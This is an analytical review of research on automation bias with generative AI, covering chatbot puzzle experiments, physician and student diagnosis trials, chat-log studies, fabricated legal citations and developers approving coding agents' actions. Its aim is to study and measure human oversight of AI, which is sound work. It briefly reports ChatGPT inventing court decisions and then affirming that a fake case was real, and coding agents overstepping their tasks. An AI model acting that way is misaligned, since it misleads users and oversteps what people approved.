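The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked through seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 had no chatbot. The other 238 had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It added a short explanation to every answer and presented the wrong ones with confidence.

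Participants opened the chatbot on 54 percent of the puzzles where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. When they opened it, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without a chatbot, people got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. The scores in the table are a better measure of its influence. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when the chatbot was wrong.

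These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so they understate its effect on people who read its answer. When the chatbot was right, people who followed it account for about 50 of the 71 percentage points. The other 21 must come from the 46 percent of puzzles on which people didn't open it. They therefore solved about 45 percent of those puzzles, much like the group without a chatbot. The same arithmetic implies that people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer solved about 19 percent of the puzzles. They would probably have solved about 46 percent without it, so the wrong answer lowered their success rate by roughly 27 points.

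Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had it rated their confidence at 77 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. The accuracy of participants with the chatbot, averaged over right and wrong advice, was about 51 percent, only 5 or 6 points higher than without it. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They were still more often right on the puzzles where they felt surer.

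Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating, rather than just making a particular error. But they measured errors, counting surrender whenever someone opened the chatbot, got a wrong answer and followed it. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73 percent of the cases where someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Some of those people may have worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting answer themselves and then seen the chatbot give the same one. Others may have expected ChatGPT to be good at short puzzles, which is a sensible reason to defer. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

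People who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire opened the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer of them. This could be because they checked more, or because they found the puzzles easier and could see that the answer was wrong.

### How often the chatbot has to be right

Shaw and Nave round the two effects to a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. From these figures it is possible to work out how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it helps on average. If it is right with probability p, the average effect of access is 25p − 15(1 − p). This is zero when

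25p = 15(1 − p), so p = 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375

Access therefore helps on average when the chatbot is right more than 37.5 percent of the time, or 36 percent using the unrounded scores.

Even a chatbot that scored below the 45.8 percent people got on the puzzles by themselves could help them, because they rejected 20 percent of its wrong answers but only 7 percent of its right ones. If they had followed every answer, the chatbot would have had to be about as accurate as they were.

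The calculation's main assumption is that people behave the same way however accurate the chatbot is. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. If a chatbot were usually wrong, people might notice and stop opening it, and it would then do less harm than the formula predicts. If it were nearly always right, they might check it less and follow a larger share of its errors, as Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model implies.

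When a chatbot is very accurate, failing to use it becomes the larger problem. If it were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would solve about 69 percent of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 95 percent. Most of the shortfall would come from puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. If a mistake the chatbot caused did three times as much harm as one it prevented, the equation would be 25p = 45(1 − p), and the chatbot would have to be right 64 percent of the time. Finally, the planted errors were all plausible, and people would presumably catch more of a chatbot's mistakes if some were absurd.

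### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment tested whether people defer more when they are short of time. All 485 participants had the chatbot for six puzzles and worked alone on one, which came at a random point. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit.

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. On the one they did alone, 33 percent of people with the limit were right, compared with 47 percent of those without it. But people with the limit didn't open the chatbot more often (50 percent of puzzles, compared with 54 percent without the limit), and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72 percent, compared with 75). They followed fewer of its right answers, 67 percent instead of 80. Some may have run out of time while typing their question or reading the reply.

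When the chatbot was right, using it made up for much of the lost time. Among people who opened it at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may differ in other ways from those who rarely or never used it.

Time pressure made it harder to recover from a wrong answer. When people with a time limit opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6 percent of cases. In another 14 percent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, which suggests that doubting the chatbot is of limited use without time to solve the problem another way.

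### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92 percent compared with 88, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

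| Condition | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle done alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rejection rate, but people also became much better at solving puzzles alone. The paid group scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than alone, and the unpaid group scored 12 points lower. Each participant did only one puzzle alone, so the larger drop in the paid group could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers. People who put more effort into a puzzle will solve it more often, and will then also see that the chatbot is wrong. The higher rejection rate may reflect this effort more than any special watchfulness toward the chatbot.

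A right answer from the chatbot also helped the paid group less, by 17 points compared with 26 for the unpaid group. With these numbers, the chatbot has to be right 31 percent of the time to break even for the unpaid group and 53 percent of the time for the paid group. The better people are at a task on their own, the more accurate a chatbot has to be to help them.

Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. A lawyer who files a chatbot's summary may not learn for months that a witness in it doesn't exist.

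### Physicians and altered advice

Puzzles require no special knowledge, and a mistake has little consequence for the participant. Physicians have training and professional habits that might protect them from automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, in which 44 physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT's advice.

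The physicians worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult conventional medical references and GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three patients.

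Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
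| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 73.3 percent is an average over three cases with errors and three without. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians who received errors scored about 62 percent on the three with errors, 23 points below the other group. About 30 percent of the physicians didn't consult ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger among those who did.

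The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap mixes the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 74 percent on the three altered cases, then sound advice raised scores by 11 points and the errors lowered them by 12. But if they would have scored 62 percent alone, the errors did no damage, and the whole gap came from the good advice that only one group received. The results are consistent with either account, or with something in between.

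The trial's comparison is roughly the right one for a hospital choosing between a more and a less accurate chatbot, but a hospital deciding whether to have a chatbot at all needs to know how its physicians do without one.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors can induce automation bias even in physicians with AI training. The result shows that the course didn't make physicians immune, but not whether it helped, since everyone had taken it. A further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

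### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague would mislead physicians in a similar way. If so, Qazi's result may have little to do with machines, because people make more mistakes when any source they have reason to trust gives them false information.

In the experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group that received the errors from a person, so it can't show that physicians defer to a chatbot more than to a person.

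However, automation bias can exist without being stronger than deference to people. The objection is a stronger challenge to the claim that physicians defer to computers more than to people, which the trial doesn't establish.

A colleague and a chatbot also differ in practice, even if their mistakes are equally persuasive. Physicians in one hospital consult many colleagues, who tend to make different mistakes, but if they all use the same chatbot, they may all receive the same mistake. Physicians also usually know which colleagues are heart specialists, while a chatbot can write just as fluently about a subject on which it is unreliable. But a chatbot may be wrong less often than a colleague, and a fair comparison would have to account for that.

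### Students and the public

Some researchers have studied people with less medical knowledge and included a group without AI, which makes it possible to distinguish the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students on 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their basic courses but not yet started their main hospital placements. One third saw no explanation, one third saw correct AI-written explanations, and one third saw misleading ones, which often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

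Solan (2026), in AACE Endocrine AI, reports that students without explanations got 21 percent of the questions right, those with correct explanations 23 percent, and those with misleading ones 9 percent. Confidence, on a three-point scale, averaged 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with either kind of explanation. Students in the misleading group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

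Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them. According to Solan, 70 percent of the wrong answers in the misleading group were the option that the explanation supported. That is about 64 percent of all the group's answers, whereas students without explanations chose the same options only about 20 percent of the time. If misleading explanations can move so many students to a wrong option, correct ones should move many to the right option, so it is puzzling that the share of right answers rose by only 2 points. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less directly to an answer. The students were also close to guessing, since a question with five options gives 20 percent by chance.

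Other experiments with medical students found a benefit. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 students and found that explanations improved accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. So the lack of benefit in Teng's trial is probably due more to its materials than to a general rule about novices.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for one patient before and after using a chatbot. The study did not plant errors. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Students who did worst at first improved the most, although some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

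Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But the students rated only how much the chatbot influenced them, and anyone who changed an answer because of it would be expected to rate it as influential, whether or not the change was right. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence of a problem, although this study, like Friedman and colleagues', had no group that reconsidered the case without assistance.

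Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes an experiment by Orson Xu's team in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. With the explanations, laypeople's accuracy was about 13 percent higher when the AI was right and about 21 percent lower when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

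If Xu's figures are percentage points, the break-even point for laypeople is 21 ÷ 34, or about 62 percent. This is much higher than the 37.5 percent for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The break-even point depends on the task, the users and the errors, so 37.5 percent isn't a general property of chatbots.

Xu and Qazi probably made different comparisons, which could explain any apparent conflict between their results for physicians. Qazi compared wrong advice with right advice, so that trial would show a gap even if right advice helped physicians and wrong advice did them no harm.

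Another question is whether students learn to handle AI errors over time. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares Teng's trial with a study by Xin that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements. Students who engaged more with AI under supervision later reported understanding it better, and better reported understanding was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain why Xin's result was more favorable than Teng's. That is possible, but Xin relied on self-reports and did not test whether students caught errors. The students in Xin's study also used image-reading software and decision support in patient records, not chatbots that sometimes gave false explanations.

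### Doctors who scored below the model

Physicians can also lose accuracy by making too little use of a model that is right. The best-known example is an early trial of GPT-4, run in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references.

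The physicians' median score per case was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92 percent. All 22 physicians whose chat records survived had consulted the model, but physicians with access to it still scored well below the model alone.

This suggests under-reliance, but it doesn't prove that physicians saw good advice and rejected it. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt over several attempts for the run without physicians. A physician who typed a short question may have received a worse answer, which they offer as a possible explanation. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. A model can write these lists in seconds, while physicians had about ten minutes per case and may have left out things they knew.

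GPT-4 reached the 92 percent with complete case descriptions that experts had prepared, so it might not have done as well in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized trials have used written cases of this kind. In a live consultation, the physician has to find out which facts matter, and a chatbot can't take an important symptom into account if it never receives it.

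A later trial supports the idea that physicians needed a better way to work with the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a customized version of GPT. This version analyzed each case separately from the physician, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticized both sets of diagnoses. Physicians using it scored 82 percent when they went first and 85 percent when the AI did, compared with 75 percent for physicians using conventional references alone. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly better than the physicians who used it.

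The 75 percent came from answers that some of the same physicians gave before seeing the AI's analysis, so part of the improvement may come from looking at the case twice. Still, the physicians ended up much closer to the AI's own score than the physicians in the 2023 trial did.

People can also do better with a model than the model does alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. They must have rejected some of its mistakes or supplied answers it missed.

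Better use of the model didn't remove its harmful effects. Everett and colleagues gave a separate score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, this score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8 percent of all cases). The researchers had not deliberately added errors to the AI's advice. Eleven of the 12 scores fell by a single point, and the researchers did not estimate how many of these changes would have hurt a real patient.

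## How closely do people check generative assistants in ordinary work?

Planted-error experiments show how people handle mistakes on tasks researchers set. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 real chatbot conversations to see how people treat answers to their own questions. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, whose users agreed to let researchers record their ChatGPT conversations.

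### Questions and objections in chat logs

Biswas and Lin had a language model classify exchanges, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Users checked an answer if they asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", challenged it if they disputed it or offered a correction, and accepted it if they carried on without doing either. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the exchanges, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the user didn't engage with it. In the remaining 368,644 exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7 percent of the time.

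That rate is approximate. One reviewer checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 89 percent of the "checking" labels, 92 percent of the "challenging" labels and 81 percent of the "accepting" labels. If every wrong "accepting" label should have been "checking" or "challenging", the true rate would be about 40 percent.

Some kinds of answer drew more questions and objections than others. In the table, a value of 2 means the ratio of checking (or challenging) to accepting was twice as high when the answer had that feature. The figures adjust for topic, answer length and position in the conversation.

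| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refused part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contained a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Contained a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggested verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These are correlations. A link may give people something to question, but people who keep demanding sources will also get more answers with links. The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the answer's features scored 0.55, while those from the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.59.

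Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin examined the tenth with the highest rates, in which users questioned or disputed at least 70 percent of answers. This group included 14 percent of the conversations about technical help but only 5 percent of those about writing. Perhaps technical users object more because they can see when code fails to run, whereas a weak paragraph has no such obvious sign of error.

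### What the logs leave out

The other 71 percent of replies don't prove that people accepted the answer without checking it. Someone can look up a claim, run the suggested code or ask a colleague, and then type the next question. The logs record none of this, so a careful user who finds no mistake looks the same as one who never checked.

The study also excludes every answer that got no reply. If each conversation ended with an answer, this leaves out at least one answer in six and every conversation with only one answer. The last answer is often the one a person goes on to use or check.

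Conversely, asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the chatbot may repeat its mistake, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right. Continuing after a right answer is appropriate reliance, so the 71 percent can't be compared with the laboratory rates at which people follow wrong answers.

### What workers report

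Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the chat. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI-assisted tasks from 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to report more.

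Confidence in the assistant may well make people check less, but people who rarely check also find fewer mistakes and so stay confident. The task could explain both, since an assistant that reliably turns notes into a table deserves more confidence and less scrutiny than one drafting a contract. Lee and colleagues accounted for some differences between tasks and users, but they did not test whether the output was right, so their survey can't show that less critical thinking led to more errors.

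People may also misjudge how much they check, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students commonly said they would check anything with real consequences, but in practice most were satisfied to see a citation and didn't open it.

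One student asked an assistant about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a link reliable because it seemed to come from a British hospital trust. The student opened the page but didn't notice that it described a training course on talking to people in distress until the interviewer asked what it was about. Even then, the student thought the claims about thyme were correct because they sounded logical. Nothing was at stake in these tasks, so the students may be more careful when something is.

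### Invented cases in court

Failures to check are better documented in law than in most work, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the decisions that a brief cites. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued an airline over an injury. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. According to the judge's later opinion, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the response with ChatGPT, which supplied decisions that did not exist. Schwartz quoted from them without having the full text of any. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without reading the cases it cited.

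Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions. The judge ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz testified that he had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it, but had never thought it could be made up. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks (2026) recalls in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

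When Schwartz's search failed, he had evidence against the citation but explained it away. Skitka's scenarios did not reproduce this form of commission error. LoDuca's lapse was different because he trusted a colleague rather than a machine.

Judges can miss invented cases too. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a public database of such decisions, lists a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*, in which the false citations involved both a prosecutor and a judge. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. Lawyers who get caught don't always check their corrections carefully. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more invented cases.

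Some people may not have set out to consult an assistant. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

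Part of the fall may only reflect delay in adding cases to the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the same decisions as the total, the other 944 cases are earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin would then have added more than 200 older cases since, and the figures for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

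The evidence on models is also mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may do better.

Totals depend on what is counted. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases and reached 100 in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

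Hicks points out that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Some of these people may not know how to look up a decision, or that they need to. Their errors are weak evidence of how closely trained lawyers check, because lawyers have the skill and a professional duty to do so.

### Code review and approval of an agent's actions

Developers can check a coding agent by reviewing the code it has written and by approving or refusing the actions it asks to take, such as running a command or reading a file. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

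In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half (52 percent) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This measure is broad, since it would count a developer who approves requests to read files without close review but carefully checks every command that could delete one.

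Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without close review. This may be because they use agents more, and so hear of more problems and face more approval requests.

Wu and colleagues' sample may be more careful than developers in general. They received 583 submissions and discarded 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly. This is sensible in a paid survey, but people who rush a questionnaire may also rush a code review. Another discarded submission contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which the respondent had apparently pasted from a chatbot without reading it.

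*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, of 115 software practitioners, in which 48 percent believed they read permission requests carefully. The paper also cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which people approved 93 percent of requests. Like the agreement rate in advice experiments, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check. If 95 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve slightly more than people did.

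Salerno and colleagues describe a simulation by Yan in which 113 people supervised a day's worth of agent actions, including requests they ought to have refused. In most cases where the agent overstepped its task, a person had explicitly approved the action.

People who approve an agent's actions automatically can still be paying attention. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did. The experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. The records can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

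Reviewers may also treat AI-assisted code differently. Salerno and colleagues cite an analysis of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Pull requests written with AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and developers merged them faster. Reviewers may have checked them less carefully, or the changes may have been simpler. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

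### The missing denominator

None of these records gives the rate at which people miss an assistant's errors. The number of known failures is the product of four things, and automation bias mainly affects the third:

Known failures = uses × share with an error × share of errors the user misses × share of missed errors that someone later catches and records

If courts recorded 400 invented-citation cases in a quarter, those cases could have come from 100,000 AI-assisted filings, with 2 percent of drafts containing an invented citation, users missing 40 percent of those, and courts catching half of the ones users missed. They could also have come from a million filings, with 1 percent of drafts containing an invented citation, users missing 5 percent of those, and courts catching 80 percent of the ones users missed. Both scenarios produce the same count, although users in the first are eight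 times as likely to miss an error.

Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable view of how often invented citations come to light, given how widely people use AI in legal work. But a low count doesn't show that lawyers check well, because it could also come from accurate models or from courts missing errors. If better models explain the recent fall, lawyers may be checking no more than before.

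Incident reports about software also don't show how much comparable work is done without an incident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80, or 28 percent of all the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. If 28 percent of all comparable work also runs with automatic approval, incidents are no more common with the setting on than off. If only 5 percent does, they are much more common with it on.

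Researchers could estimate how many invented citations reach the courts by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every case cited. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a comparable audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Unlike the court databases, this audit includes errors that nobody had reported.

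Counting invented references in submitted papers can't show how well authors check, because nobody knows how many they removed before submitting. Researchers would need the drafts to measure that. A law firm could save each draft as the assistant wrote it, count the invented cases, and see how many remained in the version the lawyer was ready to file. For coding agents, experts could judge a random sample of permission requests without knowing what the developer decided, then calculate the share of dangerous requests that developers approved. If the software also recorded whether the developer first opened the affected file or script, researchers could begin to separate developers who didn't look from those who looked and approved anyway.

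## Is the bias stronger with generative assistants than with earlier tools?

Nobody has shown that people are more prone to automation bias with generative assistants than with earlier tools. Skitka's student participants followed about 65 percent of an aid's wrong directives, and Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80 percent of the wrong chatbot answers they opened. But those experiments differed in their tasks, participants and error rates, so the type of tool may not explain the gap. Experiments show that some common features of chatbots lead people to accept more of their answers. Often, though, people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and few of these experiments included an earlier tool for comparison.

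### What a fair test needs

A fair test would change only the type of tool. Two similar groups would work on the same cases, one with a generative assistant and the other with a rule-based program or a classifier (software that sorts cases into fixed categories). Both tools would give wrong advice on the same cases, because if only their overall error rates matched, one tool's mistakes might be easier to spot. A third group would work without a tool to show how many of the errors people make anyway.

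No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent generative models make automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. A perfect test may be impossible, because a chatbot that can give only the same one-word recommendation as a classifier has lost most of what makes it a chatbot. Researchers can still change one feature at a time to see which ones affect the bias.

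He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, came closest to a fair test. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a classifier that was right 70 percent of the time. Every group got the same advice on the same cases. One group had no way to explore the reasons for the advice, while others could use a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, or an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

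| Explanation of the advice | Final answers matching the advice | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

People who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer significantly less often with the GPT-4 assistant than with the dashboard. The GPT-4 group wasn't rushing, since it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

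This is the best evidence that a generative assistant increases overreliance, but it is limited. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, and even fewer counted toward RSR. When people initially disagreed with the advice, the dashboard and GPT-4 groups switched to it equally often (57 percent), and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The GPT-4 group's RSR was also not significantly lower than the scripted chatbot group's. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group in a follow-up that was not part of their preregistered plan. The assistant only explained the classifier's advice, so the experiment did not test how people treat advice that an LLM produces itself.

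A trial with a real earlier tool had a different result. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people without professional medical training how urgently they would seek care for symptoms that a real patient had described. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 percent.

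People may have paid less attention to ChatGPT, or its advice may have been worse. The researchers had picked Ada because it was one of the best apps in earlier studies. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 90.0 percent for the apps and from 57.8 to 76.0 percent for LLMs. The choice of app could therefore decide which type of tool looks better.

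### LLM-based search and a search engine

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans, recruited online, to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some participants had a familiar kind of search engine that returned links. Others had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences but treated each query separately.

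The first four choices were routine. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up.

| Measure | Search engine | LLM-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

People using the LLM-based tool made fewer queries but asked for more in each one, often asking about both cars and both measurements at once. They rated their experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search engine.

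The query records cover 51 people who used the LLM-based tool. It gave 27 of them a wrong figure, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received correct information, in some cases because they worded the query differently, so the 47 percent doesn't mean that about half of the group caught the error. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked for it again, although it was very small for a large SUV. Users of the LLM-based tool also rated it as reliable as other participants rated the search engine.

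However, the search engine did not give its users the same wrong figure. The experiment shows that replacing search with an LLM can hurt decisions where the LLM is wrong, but not that people are more likely to believe an error from an LLM than the same error from a search engine. The researchers could have tested this by putting a web page with the same mistake at the top of the search results. The published margins of error also imply that the search group had only about 29 people. If more participants gave up on search, the slower tool, than on the LLM, those who stayed in the search group may have been unusually careful.

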